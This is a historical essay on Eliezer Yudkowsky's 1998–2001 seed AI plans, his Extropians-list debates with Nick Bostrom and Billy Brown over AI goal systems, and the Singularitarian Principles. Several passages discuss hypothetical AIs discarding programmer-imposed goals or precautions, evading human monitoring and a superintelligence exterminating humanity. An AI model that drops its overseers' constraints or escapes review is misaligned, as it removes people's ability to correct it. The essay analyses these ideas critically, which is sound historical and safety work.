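Yudkowsky planned to build the program out of "domdules", short for domain modules. Each would deal with one area of thought, much as the visual cortex deals with sight. He credited the vision researcher David Marr with anticipating the idea. Marr's model of human vision turns a flat pattern of pixels into solid objects in stages, each extracting more complex features than the last. Yudkowsky wanted similar stages for computer code. He argued that an AI needs some kind of sensory environment to give its thoughts content, and that code was the richest one available to it.

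In July 1999 Yudkowsky explained how the modules would improve one another. The ability to improve code would come from several modules working together, including one that analyses causes, one that searches through combinations of designs, and one for code itself. The task of speeding up part of the program, for example, breaks into smaller problems that need different sorts of thinking, and the program can measure how well each module does its share to find where a change would help. Yudkowsky compared this to a company that divides its work among specialists. Because all the modules would work together on improving each one, he expected the program to avoid the dead end that a single ability reaches when it can only optimise itself. This is a plausible way round one obstacle, but it does not show how far the process would go.

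Yudkowsky had not started building. When a reader asked about progress in June 1999, he replied that he needed massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community that wanted the project to happen. Meanwhile, he was designing a programming language that might eventually be good enough for the job. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a second version of the document.

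### The rule against arbitrary goals

The document's "Prime Directive" was a rule for programmers, which Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, quoted as "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." Yudkowsky had subtitled the section "No Asimov Laws". Vinge had objected to such laws because of competition, but Yudkowsky objected because he thought they would drive the machine insane. He called them "coercions", meaning commands that special code enforces regardless of the AI's own reasoning. A program with coercions is irrational by design, and he expected it to become irrational in unplanned ways too.

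Broderick replied that nobody had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously, least of all Asimov, who used them because they produced entertaining contradictions. Yudkowsky answered by quoting Asimov's report that people in AI sometimes told Asimov the laws would serve as a good guide. Yudkowsky added that he now also had to worry about venture capitalists, marketers and managers.

Broderick's more serious complaint was that the rule showed "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency". He asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence, or the same one in other circumstances, might regard as arbitrary or illogical. For example, walking towards the horizon seems dangerous to someone who thinks the world has an edge, and harmless to someone who knows it is round. Yudkowsky answered that he had never called the rule easy or even achievable, but that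 programmers should try to follow it and never break it deliberately. He then offered a new wording, which began "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Under it, programmers should triple-check the reasoning about goals, make sure the AI knows it is fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind".

The new version answers part of the objection. Programmers no longer need to know which goals a better mind would find arbitrary, and they can usually tell when they are lying to a machine or writing code to override its conclusions. But a mind that starts without goals still needs some basis for choosing them.

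In December 1998 Billy Brown, another contributor to the list, agreed that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system of such complexity, and asked why anyone should build one. He proposed a powerful tool instead, with one goal, that would stop running once it achieved that goal. It would have no module for thinking about thought, and it could write other programs but not recode itself while running.

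Yudkowsky (1998) replied that somebody would build a seed AI eventually, and that Brown wanted to remove features that were too central to useful intelligence. A program that learns has to observe which of its own methods work, and without this EURISKO would "collapse in a heap". He also doubted that the single goal would remain the tool's only one, because a fairly small blind search might be enough for it to start finding goals of its own. He gave his reasons for that last claim two months later, in an argument with Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics.

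### The interim goal system

Yudkowsky called a goal "Arbitrary" if programmers impose it when they start the program, and "Interim" if the AI derives it from what it knows. He expected an AI to act on Interim goals until it was intelligent enough to know for certain what is worth pursuing.

In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky had argued that arbitrary goals would lose to goals with reasons behind them. A seed AI redesigns itself many times, and an arbitrary goal has to survive every redesign, because nothing in the rest of the system will bring it back if it drops out. If a reasoned goal drops out, the AI can work it out again from the same reasons. Yudkowsky estimated an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which reasoned goals are certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. He thought they were nearly certain to win even if there is no such point. He also thought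 that people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity were engaging in wishful thinking.

This argument is about which goals last, so Yudkowsky needed a further premise to conclude that those goals are also right: "questions of morality are questions of truth". Philosophers call this moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. He did not claim to know that moral realism was true, and the interim goal system was supposed to work even if it was only possibly true.

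Bostrom answered "What?!?" when he read that posthumans would find their own goals through logic that was "totally independent" of the goals they started with. In reply, on 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky set out the derivation on the Extropy Institute's list. It starts from an AI with no goals at all:

1. The AI considers the proposition P, that at least one goal has a value other than zero. It gives P an unknown probability p, so the probability that every goal has zero value is 1 − p.
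2. If P is false, all choices are equally good, so the AI can ignore this possibility, as Yudkowsky had done in his own case for haste.
3. If P is true, there is some goal G with a non-zero value, though the AI does not yet know what G is or how much it is worth.
4. The unknown p multiplies the value of every choice in the same way, so it drops out when the AI compares them.

In terms of expected value, let V(a) be the value that an action a would have if P were true. If P is false, its value is 0. The expected value of a is therefore

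p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a),

and the difference between two actions a and b is

p × (V(a) − V(b)).

The AI can rank its options without knowing p, the probability that anything matters, as long as p is greater than zero. Yudkowsky was careful to write that the AI can "act as if" P were true, which is different from assuming that P is true.

The algebra is correct, but it gives the AI a reason to care without specifying what to care about. Suppose joy might have value v or value −v, and let q be the probability that it is good, given that P is true. The expected value of causing joy is then p × (2q − 1) × v. If q is one half, this is zero, and the AI has no reason to cause or prevent joy. If q is 0.6, it is positive for any p above zero. Whether the AI has reason to cause joy or prevent it therefore depends on q, which the cancelling step does not determine.

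Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote that the direction would come from the AI's knowledge. The day before, he had written that choices depend on differences in desirability, much as a heat engine depends on a difference in temperature. He thought such differences existed, because joy is more likely to be good than pain, and greater intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future.

But it is hard to see what kind of knowledge could make q greater than one half. An AI can learn that people seek joy and avoid pain, but to count this as evidence that joy is good, it needs a prior belief that connects what people seek with what is good. The programmers could supply that belief. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would prefer people who wanted particular Interim goals to get them by adjusting the AI's knowledge and methods of reasoning. The programmers would then be influencing the AI through a belief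 instead of a goal. The AI could question that belief, as the design intended, but it would still need something to judge it by.

An AI needs less knowledge to justify finding out what is right than to justify other actions. If q is one half, acting at once is worth nothing on average. An AI that could first find out whether joy is good or bad, and then act accordingly, would gain v either way, so finding out is worth p × v. Yudkowsky gave a similar example of a goal that arises from nothing. If an AI has learned that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it will think about G before it knows what G is. The original design likewise tied the unknown goal to the advantage of superintelligence over present intelligence. The AI still has to assume that it can discover G and that the search does no harm that outweighs the discovery. The search could take a great deal of computing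 power, and the atoms for it might come from people. Yudkowsky answered that humans might have intrinsic value, which is a reason to keep them at least until the question is answered.

The derivation also treats value as one number for each goal, the same for everyone. Yudkowsky guessed that the final goals of superintelligences would be "observer-independent" in this way. Values might instead be real but relative to an agent. Bostrom wanted everyone to have the chance of a long and flourishing life, but if he had to choose, he would rather give it to his friends and those he loved than to strangers. He can have a good reason to choose them even if their lives are not worth more from every point of view. If values are like that, an AI could establish that something matters to Bostrom without learning anything about what it should do itself.

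The second step has a related weakness. Even if no goal has value in Yudkowsky's sense, people will still want to live, and they will still strongly prefer some choices to others. An AI that lets this case cancel out of its decision ignores everything people would want in it. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had come to believe that programmers could give an AI default goals for the case in which life has no meaning.

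### Bostrom's fundamental values

The argument with Bostrom had begun over a proposed addition to an FAQ, which suggested programming posthumans to respect a moral code. Brown objected on both moral and practical grounds. For the moral objection, he asked readers to imagine religious parents who fit their child with a neural implant that makes the child believe fervently in their faith, with no ability ever to stop. He called this mind control and thought it would be no different to do it to a sentient AI. Bostrom preferred the term "motivation system". He argued that every agent needs one, and that a deliberately designed one is as much a part of the agent as one left to genes and accident. Brown then proposed keeping both terms, using "motivation system" when an entity can examine its morality, compare it with others and change it, and "mind control" when special software prevents this.

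Bostrom proposed giving AIs fundamental values that included respect for human rights, and wrote that "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." He thought they should want to respect those rights in the way that most people want their children to do well. He also thought house robots and other machines below superintelligence might need cruder safeguards, such as instincts that made certain harmful actions impossible. His remark about the will points to a gap in the case for letting an AI discover morality by itself, since a mind could know what is right and have no wish to do it. A later paper, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, argues that people who can build human-level AIs can give them, and any superintelligence they could build, an extremely broad range of goals, in which case high intelligence would not be evidence of good morals.

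The two men came close to agreement on 24 February. Bostrom suggested starting the AI with respect for human rights and letting it think freely about morality. Once it was intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, it could have full control over its own motives. If there was an objective morality, the AI should discover it and change its values accordingly. Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with this as "a rational outcome of the debate", though he still feared that an AI might go insane if its initial goals conflicted with those it worked out. The compromise resembles the default goals that Yudkowsky accepted the following year. It requires the AI to care about objective morality from the start, because otherwise the discovery would give it no reason to change its values.

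Brown's practical objection was that nobody can reliably work out in advance where a set of principles will lead, least of all in a mind more intelligent than our own. In his example, an AI that starts with "harming humans is wrong" might extend this to all sentient life and then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believes that it may use force to prevent murder, it could decide to blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Brown did not think this example especially likely.

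Bostrom thought one could easily avoid such results by giving the superintelligence a further desire, to interpret all its values "the way its human creators intended them". He even thought this made the problem easier, because people could state the values in ordinary language. The proposal answers the cow example well, because a superintelligence would know that its makers plainly did not mean to protect cattle by bombing restaurants. It is less helpful where the makers disagree or never considered the case, since there may be no intention to find. Someone also has to give the AI this desire before it is intelligent enough to understand what its makers meant.

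Brown said he had been thinking of human-level and moderately superhuman minds, where the difficulty remained, since even people who share a philosophy argue bitterly about what it requires in practice. Bostrom thought confinement or close monitoring should be enough for human-level AIs, and saw potential danger only in "seriously superhuman malicious intellects". Yudkowsky doubted that people could monitor even a seed AI that was still less intelligent than a human, once it had mostly designed itself. They would lack its built-in sense for code, like a blind man trying to understand a painting pixel by pixel.

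Brown also expected an intelligent mind to revise its fundamental values eventually, and to improve the system that held them. Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" He later explained the question with RatioBot, an imaginary robot on a computer screen. RatioBot has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of its small world, and these numbers are its fundamental values. It simulates everything it could do in its next ten moves and takes the course that leads to the highest number. A more advanced model also sets itself longer-term subgoals, which it can change whenever it finds better ones. If it ever considered changing its fundamental values, it would have to judge the results by the numbers already on the list.

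Yudkowsky objected that people don't work like this. They change religion, and his own highest aim had gone from surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom allowed that fundamental values could change, for example at puberty, but said that people don't usually choose such changes rationally. On his account, anyone who gives up a value for a reason is acting on a deeper value. Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were simply whatever values don't change. This was a fair objection, because hardly any example could count against Bostrom's claim. RatioBot shows that a mind with a fixed list of values is possible, but not that every intelligent mind must have one. Brown concluded that the answer would depend on the mind's design, and that some kinds of mind might be immune to values that others had chosen for them.

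Bostrom objected that "do what is right" is close to "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty. Yudkowsky replied that the aim affected what he did, since he would stop working towards the Singularity if he thought it was wrong. His reply shows that doing what is right can rank above other goals, but it doesn't explain how an AI would recognise what is right. The interim goal system had the same problem.

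By March the disagreement was about what values are. Yudkowsky held that a person's purposes are propositions that can turn out to be untrue, and he asked whether Bostrom thought his own values were true. Bostrom answered, "I don't understand that sentence." Yudkowsky was convinced that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong and that the AI would eventually replace those goals. Bostrom considered this an open question, and he felt that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

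He also asked what Yudkowsky would do if the exterminators were more than human. Yudkowsky had said he would not let selfish, badly programmed machines of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity. He was content to let transhumans make their own judgements, but he would still actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that any entity intelligent enough to be sure it was not making a horrible mistake should be able to succeed in spite of him.

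### Two AIs that redesign themselves

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky (1999) worked out an example of how a built-in goal might fail. In *Comparative AI disasters*, he imagined that he and Bostrom had each designed an AI a week earlier, with the same architecture but different goals. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximising joy, in the spirit of David Pearce, without justification. Yudkowsky's has the interim goal system. To make the comparison fair, he set it to reason that pleasure is more likely to be good than pain, so that it also works for joy. Both AIs have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". In Yudkowsky's AI, these are conclusions with reasons attached, while in Bostrom's they are certainties, further goals or special code.

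At first the two AIs make practically the same choices. Then each concludes, as Yudkowsky had only that day, that a goal is a stored shortcut. The shortcut saves a mind from working out afresh, in every new situation, why a certain kind of fact favours a certain kind of choice. There are more flexible ways to store such shortcuts, and one of the first things each AI does is replace its goal system with a better one.

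When Yudkowsky's AI replaces its goal system, it might carelessly delete its reasoning about goals and shut down. If it thinks ahead, it first translates that reasoning into the new system and continues much as before, with a few small changes in priorities. Bostrom's AI has only a command to translate, with no reasoning behind it. It might conclude that the command was a product of the inferior old system and leave it out. If any coercions remain in force, it would probably keep running, and it might then assemble new goals from knowledge that nobody had designed for that purpose. The alternative is to keep an inferior goal system.

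Yudkowsky concluded that goals should follow from many parts of an AI's knowledge, so that if one part is lost, the rest can restore it. Half an hour later, in a follow-up titled *Summary*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "Whack an arbitrary goal and it falls apart", but said that an integrated goal regenerates.

This is an advantage in a program that rewrites itself and sometimes makes mistakes. But the example depends on Bostrom's AI judging the redesign by something other than joy. An AI that wants to maximise joy would expect to produce less of it after losing the goal, so it would have a strong reason to carry the goal over, whether or not the goal was justified. It would lose the goal through an error rather than better reasoning. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild its goal only as long as it still believes that pleasure is probably good, and that belief needs support too. He admitted that if either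 designer had done his job at all properly, the AI would have "screamed for advice" before touching its goals.

The discovery also led him to call "flat wrong" a view he had held for months, that an AI would have a goal system until well into superintelligence. The night before, he had told the list that superintelligences probably have no goal systems at all. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful by definition. A military commander may feel no emotion, but he has to know what outcome he wants. Both claims can be true, because a mind can steer consistently towards an outcome without a separate component that stores it as a goal. The outcome matters to anyone in that mind's way, whether or not such a component exists.

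In these messages Yudkowsky stopped basing the design on objective morality. "Let's forget about the issue of objective morality," he wrote on 25 February. He argued that even if morality was subjective, or nothing had any value, he could still write an AI that ran without initial goals, and its choices would still change as it learned. The follow-up to his example described the case for integrated goals as "pure systems logic" that had nothing to do with morality. He did not abandon objective morality entirely, and on 3 March he was still asking Bostrom whether his values were true. But the change considerably weakened the original claim. If integrated goals last longer for engineering reasons, that is as useful to someone who wants an AI to serve joy, or themselves, as to someone who wants it to do right. The engineering argument gives no reason to expect the goals that last to be good.

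Later that March Yudkowsky posted part of an unpublished section of "Coding a Transhuman AI", on how an AI should behave before it reached superintelligence. Programmers would give the AI a set of precautions as items of knowledge, each with its justification. One was that a human must review any change to the goal system, because a small error can grow and the AI will not want to reverse it. The most important was that the AI should keep all these precautions forever, or as long as it could, and not try to work out when it might drop them. Yudkowsky admitted that this came "perilously close" to an absolute command. He said he had a similar rule in his own mind, and that no condition would make him use humanity for spare atoms. Such rules are justified because fallible minds make mistakes, so he expected a superintelligence to see that the justification no longer applied. The precautions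 would therefore not restrain the seriously superhuman minds that Bostrom had identified as the danger.

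## 1999–2000: the Singularitarians define themselves and their reasons

About a month after arguing with Bostrom over whether values can be true, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list that excluded such questions. Yudkowsky (1999) announced it to the Extropians on 5 April in *LIST*. The list was for Singularitarians, whom he described as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Members could help one another with advice and resources. Nine months later he published a long statement of what Singularitarians had in common and why they wanted the Singularity.

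### A list for practical work

Yudkowsky regarded the Extropians list as the parent of the new one, and he admired its best discussions. But he had repeatedly heard complaints that there was too little talk about what to do now, that nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

He therefore approved each subscription to the new list himself. Membership was open to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and he said his standards would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money, so he expected to require less dedication from "any random millionaire" interested in joining. He wanted the list to be worth reading for Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, even if they were only slightly interested in the Singularity. Enthusiasts with little to contribute would face the strictest standards.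 In his "nightmare scenario", a crowd of them would post misspelt, impractical proposals and argue with everything on ideological grounds, and the useful members would leave.

Most messages were to be announcements. Members could offer web space, ask where to get a brain scan, or recruit staff for a new company. Anyone could post an opinion, but only one round of response and reply could follow. A member who still disagreed could move to the Extropians list, or wait at least a week and write an equally good article in answer. Members could also vote on proposals, and if 80% supported one, they could say that "Singularitarians" held that view.

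The list excluded philosophy, ethics, morality, personal improvement techniques, and discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, and Yudkowsky made an exception for subjects too sensitive to discuss in public. He called the other questions "entirely legitimate" but sent them back to the Extropians list.

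The ban was reasonable for a working group, since weeks of argument with Bostrom and Brown had not settled what an AI should value. But it also protected the list's main assumption. Someone who feared a superintelligence might kill everyone could object to a particular project, but had no regular place on the list to argue that nobody should be hurrying to build one.

The announcement gives two dates for the list's launch. Yudkowsky first wrote that the list would open on 11 April and asked people not to post before then, but his charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999". March is almost certainly a slip, because 11 March 1999 was a Thursday, 11 April was a Sunday, and the charter itself dates from 4 April. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, repeats the March date.

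### A word for people who act

The word "Singularitarian" was older than the list. The Extropy Institute's *Lexicon of Terms* (2003) credits it to Mark Plus in 1991 and gives its original meaning as someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. Plus was inventing words that year. An earlier edition of the lexicon, which More (2001) posted to the Extropians list, credits him with "evoluture", an organism produced by evolution, in June 1991, but More listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had yet to add. The attribution thus entered the lexicon at least ten years after the supposed coinage.

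Yudkowsky also named Plus as the inventor of the word. In a later recollection quoted on the Alignment Forum, he said that Plus had not done much with it, so when he decided to build a movement he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. This recollection supports crediting Plus but does not confirm the year. It may also not be independent of the lexicon, because Yudkowsky supplied some of the lexicon's definitions.

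He had wanted to separate the Singularity from the Extropians' other ideas for some time. In November 1996, he wrote to the Extropy Institute's list that people publicising the Singularity should not mention the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

In "Singularitarian", Yudkowsky changed the meaning of "-arian" from someone who holds or promotes an opinion to someone who acts, and the meaning of "Singularity" from the idea of the event to the event itself. A person could therefore be sure that the Singularity was coming without being a Singularitarian. The stricter meaning did not last outside the group. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil later applied the word to himself without adopting Yudkowsky's principles. Yudkowsky then suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original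 activists should call themselves "elder Singularitarians".

He also invented a scale of "shock levels". The writer Alvin Toffler had coined "future shock" in 1970 for the distress that rapid change causes. Yudkowsky's scale ranks people by the most extreme future technology they can contemplate calmly. Level zero is for people comfortable with the technology around them, and level four is for those comfortable with the Singularity. He placed the Luddites, his name for people who try to suppress technology, at minus two. Another mailing list, SL4, was named after the top level. It was for discussing transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. According to the *Timeline*, its first message went out on 6 February 2000.

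### What made someone a Singularitarian

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) sets out nine principles. Yudkowsky published version 1.0 on 1 January 2000 and revised the text until 19 April 2001. By then the Institute had started to work on Friendly AI, and it had released a draft about it on 18 April. Yudkowsky almost certainly added the revised text's three mentions of Friendly AI after version 1.0.

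In an earlier draft, he had tried to define a Singularitarian precisely enough to cover even an AI. This required so many qualifications that most of the principles became uninteresting. He therefore kept four principles as parts of the definition and offered the other five as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought. Anyone could reject one of these five and remain a Singularitarian. He hoped the statement would hold the community together, and he openly wanted to shape its members by shaping how they saw themselves.

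Singularitarians disagreed about what they were working for. Some expected very fast economic growth that would end poverty, and others expected machines to turn the whole planet into computers and upload everyone into private paradises. Yudkowsky thought this disagreement should make little difference to what they did now. He may have been right about people who cannot influence which version occurs, but anyone who thinks the result depends on how the builders go about it has a reason to work on that choice. Yudkowsky also observed that people who try to imagine the most intelligent possible mind begin to reshape themselves to resemble it, and he thought this was good for them.

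**Activism.** A Singularitarian had to treat the Singularity as a goal that leads to plans and actions. Yudkowsky roughly scored helping when an opportunity arose at 25%, looking for opportunities at 50%, and full-scale planning to create them at 80%. He conceded that for many Singularitarians activism might still consist of waiting for something to do, but they had to be willing to act.

**Ultratechnology.** The Singularity had to be a natural event that people cause with technology. Yudkowsky wrote that something done by pressing a button is technology, and something done by chanting a spell is magic. A new personal philosophy would not count as greater-than-human intelligence, because greater intelligence requires better hardware. Religious people could take part as long as they kept their beliefs out of the engineering. Someone who wanted to bring about Armageddon, for example, should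 call himself an "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky was strict about this because he expected the idea to attract "a lot of loonies" once it became public.

### Sharing the outcome

The fourth part of the definition, Globalism, excluded people who wanted the Singularity for themselves alone. Yudkowsky's example was a woman who thought the first person to upload would win everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and who wanted to be that person. She was working towards an event that would qualify as the Singularity, but he called her a "posthumanist" rather than a Singularitarian.

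The principle did not require altruism. Yudkowsky compared "Singularitarian" to "libertarian". A libertarian advocates liberty for a whole society, and may do so out of kindness or because other people's freedom protects his own. Someone who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictatorship. Similarly, people could work for the Singularity to become gods, provided they thought everyone else could too. They could even believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, if they were willing to let another Singularitarian build it. They had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for most of humanity.

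A selfish person could easily accept these terms, because someone who has little chance of being first does better if everyone benefits than if the winner takes everything. Yudkowsky said he was avoiding criticism of selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies had selfish foundations, which he considered an overreaction to Communism.

He also doubted that a private Singularity was possible. He argued that the forces involved would be so much greater than any human being that differences between people would make no difference, much as a tidal wave does not distinguish between the things in a pond. This is plausible for an accident or a mind with no interest in people, but much less so for a superintelligence that serves its owner, since it could easily tell its owner from everyone else. In the later text he added that a Friendly AI might respect individual choices, but that it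 would then respect those of all sentient minds.

The principle was also meant to protect the word "Singularitarian". In 1996 another transhumanist had coined a joking term, recorded in the *Lexicon*, for the mistaken belief that the Singularity would wipe out everyone except transhumanists and that some transhumanists would be pleased. Yudkowsky feared that people who actually hoped for this might take over the word, and that critics would then be "correctly" calling Singularitarians Nazis.

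Extropianism allowed a kind of self-interest that Globalism ruled out. Max More defined Extropians as people who seek to increase extropy, which a person can do by peacefully improving only himself. That person would not meet Yudkowsky's definition if he wanted a Singularity that benefited only him. Pearce went further than either man, because his standard was the welfare of every creature that can feel. Globalism specified who had to share the outcome but not whether it had to be good, so even a Singularity that killed everyone would meet it, as long as its supporters expected to die too.

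### Ending every kind of suffering

Yudkowsky gave his main hope under **Apotheosis**, the first of the descriptive principles. He hoped, as he had in *Dreams of Transcendence*, that every human being could grow endlessly, and he dismissed endless physical pleasure as sterile by comparison. He also hoped that even selfish transhumanists would find upgrading everyone else to godhood "at least as much fun as being a god".

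Yudkowsky then made a personal case about people alive now. He wrote that he had become involved to heal the planet. "Every day, 150,000 humans die," he wrote, adding that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He listed child abuse, cruelty, illiteracy, old age, poverty and torture among the things he was working to end permanently. He could not promise to succeed, but he wanted unhappy people to know that somebody was trying. The work had also freed him from guilt, since he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye.

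The daily figure comes to about 55 million deaths for each year of delay. How far this supports haste depends on what else a year could achieve. Suppose that a Singularity would save everyone then alive with probability p, and would otherwise kill them all. There were about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so one year's deaths were about 0.9% of them. If a year of extra care raised the chance of success from p to p + d, then, counting only the people alive at the start, waiting would save more of them whenever

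(p + d) × 0.991 > p.

With a 50% chance of success, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises that chance to about 50.5%. The 55 million deaths in that year would be terrible, but a small improvement in safety would outweigh them because failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky gave no such calculation, and he would have rejected its result for two reasons. In the late 1990s he thought a superintelligence would find the right goals whatever its builders did, which makes d zero and each year of waiting a pure loss. He also thought waiting was dangerous because another technology might destroy humanity first. If that risk were 2% a year, the extra care would have to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 51.5%. The case for haste therefore depends less on the death toll than on whether care can improve the outcome and how soon another disaster might happen.

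Other Singularitarians used the altruist argument too. In his undated *Singularitarian FAQ*, written after work on Friendly AI had begun, Gordon Worley expected an end to pain and suffering and said that an early Singularity would save millions of lives. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted the Singularity "as quickly and safely as possible" and would work only on the technologies that led to it. Everything else could wait until afterwards, when progress would be much faster. This advice follows if one invention will soon supply all the others, but it would have been odd for an Extropian interested in every kind of self-improvement. The FAQ also shows that Yudkowsky wasn't the only person using the word "Singularitarian", though Worley described the Principles as just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

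### Survival, and a Singularity that kills everyone

Under **Solidarity**, Yudkowsky gave a reason for haste that appeals to anyone who wants humanity to survive. His argument has four steps:

1. If humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will eventually create a greater-than-human intelligence, whatever safeguards exist.
2. Many other things could happen to a young technological species, and the most likely disaster is a war fought with molecular nanotechnology.
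3. People will therefore create either a superweapon or a superintelligence first, and they can only influence which.
4. A superintelligence can have a conscience, whereas a weapon cannot, so it is better for the superintelligence to come first.

The argument depends on its third step, which ignores the possibility that people could avoid the war long enough to make a superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky rejected such a delay because he thought it would leave later generations with the same options and condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought a significant delay would require coercion, which would drive the work into secrecy, probably under rogue states or terrorists. That is a good practical objection to a ban, but it doesn't apply to builders who choose to take more time themselves.

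He admitted that he could not explain the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of older civilisations in the universe. He could not think of any outcome for an intelligent species that was consistent with it. A successful Singularity should have filled the universe with intelligence, and if species could avoid a Singularity, some should have done so. He took the absence to mean that something mysterious happens to every species. It could equally mean that intelligent species are extremely rare, in which case it is not evidence of what happens to them.

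Yudkowsky then considered the worst case, in which everyone somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought that it "might still be a goal" for all of humanity. As in 1998, he saw much more point in dying to bring about something better than in dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He considered such a Singularity far less attractive than Apotheosis, but thought it might be the best choice available.

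He wrote only that this "might" happen, and he partly wanted readers to face a frightening possibility so that it would scare them less. He also included himself among the dead, as Globalism required. Still, the machine he described would kill as many people at once as ordinary causes kill in more than 110 years. That conflicts badly with the concern for the people who die each day, unless the machine's existence has a value that can outweigh all those lives.

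Yudkowsky still took seriously the idea of an objective good that superintelligences would discover. Under Apotheosis he imagined minds that had no particular reason to value humans and so broke them up for spare atoms. Perhaps they would be right, he wrote, and people intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide. This follows only if the superintelligences' goals are correct. An extremely capable superintelligence could still pursue something worthless, and then the deaths would have led to nothing better.

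Even if humanity's successor were better, the comparison with old age is misleading. People who die of old age have usually lived most of a life, and other people live on after them. A humanity that never built a superintelligence might last for thousands of years before it died out. Yudkowsky had argued that it could not last forever, but the lives lived in that time would still have value. He also did not explain how all of humanity could come to share the goal. Billions of people knew nothing about the Singularity and had not been asked about it, and a few programmers could start it without them.

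He had taken a somewhat different position with Bostrom in March 1999, when he promised to oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. In the 2001 revision he still thought superintelligences would probably be highly ethical, but he considered it unknown whether this would mean kindness and love. He wrote that if there was no objective morality, he would choose Apotheosis as the meaning. But he left the Shiva passage in the text.

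### The appeal of a greater mind

Yudkowsky allowed people to join out of simple curiosity about the Singularity, and his own deepest reason was also about knowledge. Under **Intelligence**, he asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, or whether Socrates could have predicted the 1800s. Every earlier thinker had lacked some argument that later people consider essential, and he knew that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He inferred that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be discovered, and that humanity might be too young to understand the final grounds for its choices. He concluded that people should create a mind that could understand them, and called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

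Past mistakes are a good reason for humility about present values, but they do not show that a more intelligent mind would act on better ones. Bostrom had pointed out this gap when he wrote that understanding is not enough. The same humility applies to Yudkowsky's own argument, because if he was missing a fundamental argument, it might have been one against creating such a mind quickly.

In the revised text he connected this principle with Friendly AI, which he said should equal or exceed human ability in philosophy and not just follow some particular brand of altruism. He also used the principle to guard against fanaticism. He wrote that he might be a fanatic, but not a stupid one, and that he would keep his sense of humour and his ability to question his own cause.

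### No leaders and no bans

The remaining principles concern how Singularitarians should treat one another and the rest of the technological world. Under **Independence**, each Singularitarian was to regard the Singularity as a personal goal and carry on even if all the others died. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Alice is not Bob's patron, and Carol owes Bob no obedience, since each is using the others to reach their own goal. This works well while all three want the same thing. If Carol decides that Bob's design is dangerous, they can no longer use the shared goal to decide who should give way. Yudkowsky himself was unsure how the arrangement would work in practice.

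The principle of Independence came up in September 2000, when members were considering a vote on whether to call themselves "Singularitarians" or "Singularians". On the Extropy Institute's list, John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash his mouth out with soap, wrote "This is not a cult", and said that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. Broderick suggested "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky replied on the same list that what mattered was the Singularity itself, a future physical event, not who had invented or promoted the idea. He had no formal power over the others, but he had chosen the members of the Singularitarian list and written the Principles, so in practice he had far more influence on the group than Independence suggests.

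**Nonsuppression** meant that Singularitarians should not try to stop other people's technologies. Yudkowsky applied this even to nanotechnology. He believed it would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, but he opposed banning or even regulating its development. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one technology would soon spread to others, including AI. He did favour restricting the spread of existing dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

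He also compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Yudkowsky's version, the players were transhumanists who feared nanotechnology and transhumanists who feared AI. If each side campaigned against the other's technology, both would lose to people with less foresight.

The analogy is reasonable for rivals who compete for money or public support, but Yudkowsky was discussing people who believe that the other side's technology will destroy the world. For them, leaving each other alone does not earn three points, because everyone may die. They would need another reason to hold back, such as his argument that a ban would make the danger worse.

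His ethical reason for opposing suppression was that people cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards. He could not presume to know better than the people developing a dangerous technology, and for all he knew, their research might be necessary for AI. The same humility applies equally to a small group that wants to create a superintelligence on everyone's behalf, but Yudkowsky used it only to argue against suppression. Since he would not try to slow nanotechnology down, he planned to avoid the war by finishing the AI first.

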